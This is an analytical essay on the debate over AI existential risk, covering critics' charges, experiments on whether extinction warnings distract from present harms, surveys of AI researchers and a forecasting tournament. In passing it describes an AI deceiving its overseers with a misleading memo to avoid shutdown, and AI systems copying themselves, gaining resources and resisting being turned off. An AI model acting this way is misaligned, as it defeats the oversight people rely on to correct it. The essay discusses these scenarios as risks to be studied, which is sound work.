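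Gebru and Torres disagree. They argue that the ideal behind AGI comes from the eugenics tradition, and that racism, sexism, ableism and similar attitudes therefore remain widespread among the people trying to build it. As a result, they say, these people build systems that harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, and use the language of "safety" to escape accountability. They conclude that researchers should build systems for defined tasks, whose safety they can test, instead of trying to build AGI.

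An idea's origins are a good reason to look for the old prejudices in the people who hold it now, but they don't prove that those people share them. The email on race and intelligence attributed to Scott Alexander is the kind of evidence that would help, but it would not show that such attitudes cause the harms. A program that screens tenants can discriminate because it was trained on past decisions, whatever its programmers believe.

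The bundle also groups MIRI with the companies that MIRI wants governments to stop. Ozy Brennan, in Asterisk, asks whether the label "actually tell[s] us anything". It is little help in predicting what someone wants done about AI, because people inside the bundle hold opposite views on that question. Gebru and Torres, like MIRI, want researchers to stop trying to build a machine that can do everything, so their recommendation is closer to MIRI's than to OpenAI's.

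### Whether the warnings are false, distracting or tainted

These replies contain three different charges, and each could be true without the others.

Calling the warnings false is a reply to their premises, provided that the version under attack is one that people hold. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) rightly examines each link in the argument, from an intelligence explosion through superintelligence to lethal misalignment. But it describes both *AI 2027* and Yudkowsky and Soares's book as near-certain predictions for the next decade, while the book's prediction depends on somebody building superintelligence and sets no such deadline. Evidence that the warnings are false would have to come from AI itself, for instance from systems that kept their intended goals as they grew more capable.

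The charge of bad ideology is about where the warnings come from. Critics could support it by showing that the ideology skews its holders' judgement, for example with a record of forecasts that erred in the direction their beliefs favoured. That would be a reason to trust their word less, but rejecting the argument itself because of its origin would be the genetic fallacy. The charge also hardly applies to a signatory who came to the worry by another route.

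The distraction charge is harder to classify, because it could be true even if AI does threaten everyone. Someone who thinks extinction is likely will reply that the attention is well spent, so the charge depends on a further belief, usually that the danger is small or remote, or that talking about it does not reduce it. Critics who don't defend that belief have skipped the main question. Still, the charge is not an evasion when aimed at the extinction statement. The signatories said that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority, and anyone who claims priority for one problem invites comparison with others. Critics who make the charge dispute that claim to priority directly, though they do not address MIRI's forecast.

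The charge also needs evidence that the warnings do distract from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the charge into steps and questions each. One step is that talk of extinction increases hype and investment. The paper suggests a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT increased investment, which then made people worry about extinction. Another step concerns technology executives. The paper accepts that executives who resist regulation while offering to regulate themselves could well distract from present harms, but doubts that talk of extinction made them prominent. It also points out that companies show strong concern about immediate harms because those damage their brands.

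### Hoes and Gilardi's experiments

The best direct test of this charge is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich. Between February and June 2024, they ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. They recruited participants through the survey platform Prolific and balanced the samples for gender and political ideology. Study 1 had 3,000 Americans, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans.

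In each study, Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned people to one of four groups. Three groups each saw five headlines with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to human existence, its immediate harms, or its benefits. The fourth group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten the headlines and opening lines from real news items in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated AI's capability to cause various outcomes. In the later studies, they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how large the impact would be.

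The extinction headlines made people more worried about extinction. They raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points in Study 1 and 0.25 in Study 3, on a five-point scale. If the headlines also distracted people from immediate harms, such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs, concern about those harms should have fallen. This table shows the effect on that concern, with a plus sign where people who had read about extinction rated the immediate harms higher.

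| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
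| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines made no difference. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and because testing that many will produce some striking results by luck, they adjusted the p-values upward. At the usual threshold of 0.05, only one effect in the table is clearly different from zero, and it goes against the distraction charge.

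The drop of 0.42 in Study 2 is the best evidence for the distraction charge, and it narrowly misses the threshold. Study 3, which was meant partly to check such results, was larger and had participants rate every statement instead of one from each category. The drop did not reappear. A rough calculation from the published figures puts the true effect in Study 3 between a fall of 0.2 and a rise of 0.4 on the ten-point scale. That range allows a small distraction effect, but not one as large as Study 2's.

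People in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones. So if extinction stories had been crowding out other worries before 2024, the effect was limited.

The experiments' design limits what they can show. Participants saw only five headlines, far fewer than in a year of news. The headlines changed fears about extinction itself by only about a quarter of a point, so there was little reason to expect large effects on concern about other dangers. Participants also didn't have to choose between dangers, since they could rate every one ten out of ten, whereas a newspaper that runs an extinction story on its front page has to move another story inside.

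*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, takes the study as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true", but an experiment on readers' concern cannot show that much. Its author also objects that Hoes described existential fears as "sci-fi doom" when she announced the paper, and takes this as a sign that any bias she had ran against the result. That inference is reasonable, and it shows that people who use a mocking label can still produce evidence that helps those they mock. Hoes was more careful about the finding, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems.

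### Funding and lawmaking

People can worry about both extinction and present harms, but money and legislative time are limited. A foundation that gives a grant to study runaway AI cannot spend the same dollars on wrongful arrests, and a parliamentary committee can hold only so many hearings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a September 2026 review, makes this distinction. It counts Hoes and Gilardi's result against a simple version of the charge, about individuals, but treats the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as an open question. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can overlook documented harms.

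The evidence on institutions is mostly argument and example. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports, for example, that Britain's House of Lords called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from nearer problems such as cyber attacks and child abuse material, though its committee would not rule out a catastrophe. The article also makes a complaint that surveys in America and Britain could not pick up, that wealthy countries decide which risk counts as the most important and people in poorer countries bear the harms that then get less attention.

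A proper test of the distraction charge would check whether funders who began funding work on extinction risk after the spring of 2023 gave less to work on discrimination or labour. Even a fall would be hard to interpret, because much of the money for AI safety comes from foundations close to effective altruism, which might never have paid for the other work.

In the Centre for Future Generations' *AI risk communication for public mobilization*, Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while extinction came last in every demographic group. The evidence is indirect, but a theme that moves voters so little is unlikely to be crowding out their other concerns about AI. If extinction warnings do distract from present harms, they are more likely to distract officials and funders.

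### Alliances between the two camps

Some researchers had tried to connect present harms with extinction risk before the dispute began. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the political and social damage from existing AI can worsen other existential risks, even without a superintelligence. The pause letter cites it in the same note as "Stochastic Parrots". In August 2023, the safety researchers Brauner and Chan argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that dealing with AI's current problems could also help prevent extinction.

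People from both sides also signed public statements together. VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement* reports that Gebru and researchers from Google DeepMind signed the same statement against AI harms. Alondra Nelson, a former White House adviser who shared it, quoted a working group's view that present harms and future "uncertain hazards" both deserve urgent attention. In October 2023 the Future of Life Institute joined Encode Justice, a youth organisation, in a letter asking for three American policies to address current and future harms together.

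The institute still fears extinction. Its 2025 statement, which has 134,015 signatures, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and a scientific consensus that it is safe. In March 2026, it published the Pro-Human AI Declaration on behalf of what it calls a broad coalition. In its summary of the declaration, the institute warns of machines replacing people in more and more roles and of power gathering in unaccountable institutions, but does not mention extinction.

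## Whether AI researchers know the arguments they reject

AI researchers have more reason than voters to know the argument for AI risk, and people give their doubts more weight. If researchers reject the argument without having heard it, the rationalists' complaint is largely right about them. The evidence from surveys and interviews is mixed. Many researchers do not know terms such as "instrumental convergence", but those who do are only slightly less sceptical on average, and many who hear the argument explained still reject it.

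### Severin Field's survey

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked AI experts what they believed about existential risk from AI and whether they knew the ideas behind the concern. Field ran the survey during a fellowship at ERA, an AI-safety programme in Cambridge. Of the 1,090 people emailed, 111 responded. Most of the people emailed had written papers for NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. About 100 were doctoral students, and about 20 were Field's LinkedIn contacts. Most of the safety researchers who responded came from the ERA fellowship.

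Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16 percent worked in industry and 9 percent worked on AI safety. The safety group's published average ratings are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that they come from only seven people.

Participants first rated how well they knew eight concepts, four from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning, on a five-point scale from "Never heard of it" to "Know it well". This table shows how many knew no more than each concept's name.

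| Concept | Meaning | Knew at most the name |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | how to make AI systems reliably pursue human values | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | agents with very different goals would seek the same means | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | AI should do what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 77% |
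| Machine learning algorithms | methods by which computers learn from data | 0% |
| Logistic regression | a standard way to estimate the probability of a yes-or-no outcome | 2% |
| Empirical risk minimization | choosing the model with the smallest average error on the training data | 43% |
| Markov random fields | a way to represent which variables depend directly on which others | 41% |

Instrumental convergence matters most here because it supplies the motive in premise 4 of MIRI's argument. In the abstract, Field writes that only 21 percent of the experts "had heard of" it. But the detailed results show that 21 percent knew the idea well or fairly well, another 16 percent knew a little about it, and some of the remaining 63 percent had heard the name. The abstract therefore understates how many of the experts had heard of the idea.

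The true figure is still striking, especially because people who care about AI safety were probably more likely to answer. But someone can know an idea without knowing the term for it. Forty-three percent of these experts knew at most the name of empirical risk minimization, although anyone who trains a model in the usual way is doing it. Fifty-one percent agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, while only 37 percent knew even a little about instrumental convergence. So at least 14 percent accepted something close to the conclusion without knowing what the term meant. They may have worked it out themselves or picked up the idea from films.

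The safety researchers, for their part, were slightly less familiar with the machine-learning concepts than their colleagues, above all with Markov random fields. Field reports the same tendency among the more worried participants generally. Seven people are too few to establish much about a profession. Still, a sceptic who hears that critics of AI safety have not done the reading could fairly ask whether the people worried about AI have read enough about machine learning.

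### What the experts believed

Field then asked participants to rate nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field had used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to pick out the main objections in 42 interviews with AI researchers, and based the statements on those objections. In the table, "agree" includes "strongly agree", and the last three columns are average ratings.

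| Statement, slightly shortened | Agree | Safety | Academia | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs, now or later, may have a welfare that matters morally | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing machine-learning approaches can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
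| Catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

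Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. This high bar may explain some of the doubt about whether existing approaches could reach AGI.

Seventy-seven percent of the experts thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent thought people generally overstate those risks. The two figures add up to 120 percent, so at least a fifth of the experts must have agreed with both. Counting these people as either dismissive or alarmed would be wrong, because they think the risks deserve researchers' concern but would probably find MIRI's 90 percent far too high.

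Many of the respondents' doubts concern premise 1 of MIRI's argument. Forty-two percent thought AGI too distant to worry about, and only 27 percent thought existing approaches could produce it. The 37 percent who expected AIs to remain tools without goals were rejecting premise 2. The five-point ratings don't show whether anyone had good reasons, but these respondents at least disagreed with claims that MIRI makes.

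Field sorts the answers into two outlooks, AI as a controllable tool and AI as an uncontrollable agent, and links this split to a difference between engineering and philosophical thinking. People who saw AI as a tool tended to want AGI sooner and to know less of the safety literature.

### Whether unfamiliarity explains the doubt

The more familiar participants were with instrumental convergence, the less they tended to agree that people overstate the risks. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in the answers. With a correlation of this size, if two experts picked at random differ on both questions, the one who knows the concept better will be the more worried about 57 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance.

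The estimate is also uncertain because there were only about a hundred respondents. The true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.05 to −0.4, which would account for between almost none and 16 percent of the variation. A single rating on a five-point scale is a crude measure of what a person thinks, which makes correlations look smaller than they are. Even so, Field goes too far in concluding that lack of familiarity "strongly correlated" with lower concern.

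Among participants who were familiar with scalable oversight, 15 percent thought we can always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 percent of the rest. But only 23 percent of the experts were familiar with scalable oversight, which is between 20 and 26 people, so the 15 percent is three or four individuals. This group probably included the seven safety researchers, whose average score of 1.29 means that none of them can have agreed with the statement. Leaving out all seven raises the familiar group's figure to about 22 percent, and with so few people the remaining gap could easily be chance.

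Even a large, certain correlation would not show that ignorance causes scepticism. People who already fear AI have a reason to read about it, and they pick up the vocabulary as they read. Students who apply for an AI-safety fellowship, for example, were usually worried before they applied. It may also be that neither causes the other, since having friends in the rationalist community might make people both worried and well read. Each of these explanations would produce the same pattern in a survey taken at one moment.

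Field suggests that scepticism "may stem more from unfamiliarity with alignment literature than fundamental disagreement with its premises". The survey is equally consistent with another explanation, that people who find the premises implausible stop reading.

### Four short readings

Field's survey also included an experiment that could help separate these explanations. Each participant rated the nine statements, read one of four passages chosen at random, then rated the statements again. One passage, by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, summarised the fears about alignment. Another came from Bill Joy's "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", a well-known warning mostly about other technologies. The most vivid, from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, described a near future of very rapid progress. The last, a *WIRED* article about preventing misuse of AI, mentioned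 neither AGI nor extinction and served as a baseline.

If sceptics doubt the danger mainly because nobody has explained it to them, an explanation should make them more concerned. Field's participants did become slightly more concerned after the readings, but the change was too small to show that the readings had any effect. Participants responded similarly even to Aschenbrenner's dramatic scenario and the *WIRED* piece. They found Russell's passage the most convincing of the four, but it did not clearly change their beliefs either.

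This counts against the idea that ignorance is the main obstacle, though not heavily. Only 87 people reached the final third of the survey, or about 22 for each passage, and Field could easily have missed a shift of half a point with groups that small. Hoes and Gilardi needed thousands of participants to detect the shift of about a quarter of a point that their headlines produced. The reading also took less than five minutes, which is too little time to learn a field's literature. Forecasters who debated the question at length offer a stricter test.

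Participants' comments on the passages are more revealing than the averages. One objected that the reading extrapolated naively from a graph, and that by the same reasoning transistors would eventually become smaller than physics allows. Another compared it with the futurist Ray Kurzweil's predictions that computers would match the human mind once a chip had as many transistors as a brain has neurons. Asked about misconceptions, someone wrote that language models have broad understanding but no "intrinsic motivations or objectives". These premise-level replies dispute premises 1 and 2. One participant dismissed a passage as "the usual dramatic narrativization of events", which is closer to a label, but also complained in the same comment of a lack of evidence. Field chose which comments to publish, so they cannot show how common each kind of reply was.

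### Vael Gates's interviews, 2022

Field drew the nine statements from 42 of the 97 interviews that Vael Gates held with machine-learning researchers in February and March 2022, about nine months before the release of ChatGPT. Nearly all the researchers were selected from people who had submitted papers to two leading conferences. Gates explained the argument to them and asked what they thought, so they had heard it before they judged it.

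Gates put two claims to the researchers. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The second was that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut off or limited. Gates gave the example of an AI chief executive whose plans keep failing because people shut it down. It needs their approval, and they want a one-page memo, so it writes one that leaves things out. The two claims correspond roughly to premise 3 and to the motive in premise 4.

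| | Claim about designers' intentions | Claim about avoiding shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Called it valid at some point | 55 | 55 |
| Never called it valid | 40 | 36 |
| Gave no answer | 2 | 6 |

This count favors the argument because it treats anyone who ever called a claim valid as accepting it. At least 18 people who called the claim about designers' intentions valid also called it invalid elsewhere in the same conversation. The analysis is also weaker because Gates did not ask everyone every question and one person classified most of the answers.

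Seventy-six percent of the researchers had heard of AI safety, but only 41 percent had heard of AI alignment. Of the 55 who accepted the claim about designers' intentions, 30 had never heard of alignment. The claim was accepted by a little over half of those who had never heard of alignment and slightly more than 60 percent of those who had. Researchers who already knew the field were therefore not much more likely to agree, and many of the others needed only one conversation to accept the claim.

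This supports part of the rationalists' complaint, because in 2022 many AI researchers had never heard an argument that they found reasonable once it was explained to them. But around four in ten heard the same explanation and never accepted the claim, which counts against the rest of the complaint.

The people Gates interviewed also gave reasons. Some thought that engineers would solve alignment as a normal part of developing AI, or would test each system and add safeguards before releasing it. Others said that developers would not choose an objective that caused such trouble, or that alignment did not need to be perfect. Several pointed out that humans are badly aligned with one another and the world survives. The most common replies to the claim about shutdown were that nobody would design the system's objective that way and that humans or other AIs would be watching it. Seventeen people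 worried more about misuse, and 11 thought other large dangers were worse. MIRI's researchers have answers to most of these objections, including the one about tests. But the interviewees had considered the argument, if briefly, and most of their objections concern its premises.

Those who accepted both claims had notably higher h-indices, a rough measure of how much a researcher publishes and is cited. The sample was small and messy, but the finding doesn't support the idea that only marginal figures took the argument seriously.

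Five or six months later, Gates asked the participants whether the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs. Of the 82 who replied, 42 said it had, and 12 said they had taken some new action in their work. A lasting effect was more common among people who had not called the claim about designers' intentions valid (about 60 percent) than among those who had (45 percent). The sceptics may have heard more that was new to them, but Gates did not ask in which direction their beliefs had moved. None of the 13 people who had expressed some interest in working on alignment reported doing anything new.

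### The AI Impacts surveys

Field and Gates studied about a hundred people each. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed far more AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Katja Grace led all four surveys, and the paper on the 2016 survey was among the most widely discussed scientific papers of 2017. Almost all the questions stay the same from one survey to the next (AI Impacts, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023), so researchers can track opinion over time, but any badly worded questions are repeated too.

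The best-known question concerns the probability that future progress in AI will lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Someone who expects humanity to survive under the permanent control of machines should count that outcome too, so newspapers that report the answers as a probability of extinction omit part of what the question covers.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the answers 2,778 researchers gave in October 2023. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38 and 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. The figure in the headlines was a 5 percent chance that AI would wipe out humanity.

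The next survey took place in 2024, but AI Impacts did not publish it until September 2026. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander 2026) gives its main results. Of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, more than half put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 10 percent or higher, and 72 percent wanted AI-safety research to have a higher priority. Most were academics with no company affiliation, so Alexander argues that the warnings are not an industry marketing scheme. He also guesses that the numbers would be higher now. That is plausible, but the increase since 2023 may be small, because 51 percent of respondents to that year's survey had already put the chance at 10 percent or higher on one wording of the question.

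These surveys do not measure whether respondents know the argument, and a person can write down "10 percent" after a few seconds' thought. But a researcher who gives that answer is not dismissing the danger. If the sample is at all representative, people who think the idea absurd were a minority in the field by 2024, even if they appear often in the press. Most researchers are still well short of MIRI's near-certainty, as are many people who have worked on the question for years. In February 2026, 59 leading figures in AI safety and the study of existential risk answered a similar question before a summit, and their median estimate for this century was 25 percent.

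Critics' main charge, summed up in the headline of Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, is that AI Impacts frames its questions in a way that inflates the danger. A result from 2022 shows that the wording matters. Respondents asked about AI causing extinction or disempowerment in general gave a median probability of 5 percent. Others, asked only about this happening because humans could not control advanced AI, gave 10 percent, although the narrower outcome cannot be more probable than the general one. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the estimates are evidently imprecise. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace replies that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust the method is. Grace and colleagues also checked whether particular groups were more likely to take part.

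### Researchers' biggest worries

O'Donovan, Stilgoe and three others at University College London think AI Impacts is wrong to ask researchers for probabilities, because doing so treats them as if they had special knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain and varied their opinions are. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) instead asked people in the summer of 2024, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and let them answer in their own words.

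They invited almost 100,000 people who had published AI papers and analysed 4,260 responses, of which 3,718 answered that question. The most common answer was malicious use (10.6 percent), followed by misuse (9.9), misinformation (8.8) and jobs (7.1). Only 3.4 percent named existential risk, fewer than the 5.1 percent who were worried about hype.

The 3.4 percent figure for existential risk somewhat undercounts people with worries like MIRI's. O'Donovan and colleagues counted alignment and control (4.0 percent), advanced AI (2.0), unspecified fears about safety (1.6) and disempowerment (1.0) separately. Together with existential risk, these come to 12 percent at most, since one answer could fall into several categories. At 12 percent, the group would be about as large as the one worried about malicious use, but still a small minority.

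This is hard to reconcile with the AI Impacts survey from the same year, since someone who truly believed in a one-in-ten chance of permanent catastrophe might be expected to name it before misinformation. The samples differ, because O'Donovan and colleagues included social scientists and people who only apply AI in other fields. The questions also differ. The London results don't show extinction as a fear if a researcher ranks it second, while AI Impacts respondents had to give a number even if they had never thought about extinction. The most likely explanation is that many researchers accept a substantial risk when asked but seldom think about it otherwise. If so, they neither ridicule the arguments nor engage seriously with them, a possibility that both sides' accounts of the dispute largely leave out.

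In the London survey, 51 percent of respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24 percent disagreed. Among those who thought it inevitable, 5 percent named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1 percent of those who did not. Hype was the main worry for 2 percent of the first group and 10 percent of the second. Gates had found something similar in 2022, when people who thought AGI would never happen were less likely to accept the argument about alignment. Whether researchers expect very capable AI seems to matter at least as much as whether they know the vocabulary, and they can reasonably disagree about what to expect.

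Everyone who ran these surveys had a stake in the results. Field held an AI-safety fellowship. O'Donovan and colleagues point out that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk, and they recommend that policymakers work on problems the public already cares about "rather than speculating on future potential risks". Each survey's results suited its organisers, which doesn't make any of the answers false but is a reason to read the questions closely.

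Opinion may also have moved since 2024. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. Sandle takes this as a sign that unease has spread beyond "a small group of safety campaigners". Slowing down is a much weaker demand than the worldwide halt in MIRI's premise 5, and a researcher could support it out of concern about jobs or misinformation without having heard of instrumental convergence.

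## Forecasters who studied the arguments and still disagreed

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, had worried experts and sceptics debate the danger from AI for eight weeks, far longer than Field's short readings took. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts in tournaments. By the end, each side could explain the other's arguments, but their estimates of the danger still differed by a factor of more than a hundred.

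### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 2022

The institute first tried this in a tournament that ran from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, on other dangers such as nuclear war and pandemics, or on existential risk in general. Participants first made forecasts alone, then joined a team of only superforecasters or only experts, then moved to a mixed team, and finally read another team's reasoning before making their final forecast. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the tournament rewarded accurate predictions and written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Participants therefore had an incentive to listen to good arguments as well as explain them.

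The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent, and the median AI expert put it at 3 percent. For an AI catastrophe, meaning the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the figures were 2.13 and 12 percent. The experts also rated other dangers higher than the superforecasters did, but the difference was greatest for AI. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), their report on the institute's second attempt, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recall that neither group persuaded the other much in the first.

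Readers of the results suspected the debate was too shallow. Scott Alexander thought many participants had barely met the arguments about AI before and had too little time to absorb them in a couple of months that also covered a dozen other questions. Peter McCluskey, who took part, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. McCluskey also admitted to having spent so long on LessWrong that he "mostly forgot the existence of smart people" who considered recent AI mostly hype, and was unprepared to answer them. If the sceptics did not hear a good case for AI risk, this lack of preparation was part of the reason.

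### Eight weeks of argument, 2023

The institute designed its second study to meet these objections. In April and May 2023 it brought together 22 people, 11 on each side. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 percent in the tournament and had given good reasons. The concerned group consisted of AI-safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended many of them.

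The sceptics began by reading *The Most Important Century*, Holden Karnofsky's series on why AI could soon transform the world, and other material Open Philanthropy's staff had suggested. Most of them attended three question sessions with specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and both had to summarise the other's view. The rest of the debate took place on an online forum. The institute paid participants by the hour, for up to ten hours a week. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

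The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The institute defined such a catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| Probability of catastrophe | Sceptics, start | Sceptics, end | Concerned, start | Concerned, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |
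| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth, but much of that had little to do with the debate. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take the danger seriously after the release of GPT-4. One of those three went from 60 to 30 percent. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error.

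A few sceptics did change their minds because of an argument. One raised their forecast from 0.4 to 1.1 percent after considering a period in which AI systems were gaining control over people but were not yet clearly superior, and might therefore come into conflict with them. Another saw about an even chance that events in the next seven years would change their forecast, almost certainly upward. Someone who expects to become more worried on average should be more worried already, so this sceptic raised the forecast tenfold, though only from 0.000001 to 0.00001 percent.

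At the end, the institute asked all participants for the three best arguments on each side. Rosenberg and colleagues found that each group's summary of its opponents' arguments largely matched what the opponents had written themselves. One sceptic, under the alias Blake, included the other side's irritation in the summary, writing of the sceptics' "smug dismissiveness" and their lack of any convincing answer on instrumental convergence. The institute itself judged how well the summaries matched, and a harder test would have asked outsiders to tell the imitations from the originals. Some participants also complained that the other group misunderstood them. Still, the summaries are much better evidence of understanding than a survey in which people rate their own familiarity with a term.

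Most of the sceptics' reasons concerned premises that MIRI's researchers hold. They argued that AI would take until after 2100 to become dangerous enough, which bears on premise 1. Against premise 3, they argued that systems trained on human data would probably pick up human values. Against premise 4, they argued that killing everyone is extremely hard, and that a machine would often have easier ways to achieve its goals than deception and violence. Concerned participants replied that an AI that needed resources would have no reason to leave the Earth's resources under human control, and that even a system with limited goals could have an incentive to seek power.

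Some remarks were about the people rather than the arguments. Blake also wrote that the concerned side spent "too much time in silos that lack ideological diversity". But Blake and the other sceptics had read the case, questioned its defenders and written out their objections, so it would be unfair to say they had dismissed it without a hearing.

The study is weaker evidence about sceptics in general, because the institute picked people who had taken part in the tournament, still put the risk below 1 percent, and had careful reasons for doing so. People who had never thought about AI might have been easier to persuade.

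### The search for cruxes

A crux is a question whose answer would change what someone believes about a larger question. Two people who disagree about extinction in 2100 can't wait until then to learn who is right, but they may be able to find an event before 2030 that would bring their views closer. Participants and organisers proposed about 250 candidate cruxes. The institute turned the most promising into 33 questions that got about ten minutes each and four that got about an hour, one of which looked ahead to 2070.

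For each candidate crux, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if the event happened. The strongest crux was whether METR or a similar testing group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI could plan how to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down in the real world. The forecasts of Blake and Yael, a concerned participant, show how the institute calculated a crux's effect.

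| | Blake | Yael | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that METR finds these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk of catastrophe, as estimated in 2023 | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Risk if METR finds them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk if METR does not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

The last row follows from the others, so participants did not estimate it. Yael's 22.9 percent must equal the average of the figures for the two possible outcomes, weighted by how likely Yael thinks each outcome is: 0.315 × 30.5 + 0.685 × 19.4 = 22.9.

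To calculate the expected gap, the institute uses a probability of 22.2 percent for the event, a compromise between Blake's 15 percent and Yael's 31.5. The expected gap is 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points. That is one point less than the original 22.7, so the crux removes a little under 5 percent of the disagreement. The published figure is 5.35 percent because the institute measures disagreement on a logarithmic scale, where a move from 0.1 to 0.2 percent counts for more than a move from 15 to 18 percent.

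If METR found the abilities, Blake and Yael would end up further apart, and they would come closer only if it found nothing and Yael became less worried. The effect is also small partly because Yael's forecast already accounts for both outcomes, so by Yael's own odds the expected change is zero. The one-point reduction comes entirely from using a compromise probability lower than Yael's. Two people who reason consistently can therefore rarely expect a single question to settle a large disagreement, since if they agreed on what it would show and how likely that was, they would not be so far apart now.

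The table below also gives the groups' median forecasts for some of the other candidates. Each figure is a separate median, so the numbers in a row may not be exactly consistent with each other.

| Event by 2030 | Chance of it: concerned / sceptics | Concerned group's risk: if yes / if no | Sceptics' risk: if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds the abilities above | 25% / 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% / 0.10% |
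| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their own estimates | 20% / 3% | 6% / 32.4% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 28% / 16.7% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 18.9% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| AI solves one of several famous open problems in mathematics | 10% / 20% | 20% / 23.8% | 0.12% / 0.10% |
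| The US economy grows by 4% a year or more on average | 25% / 10% | 25% / 25% | 0.10% / 0.10% |

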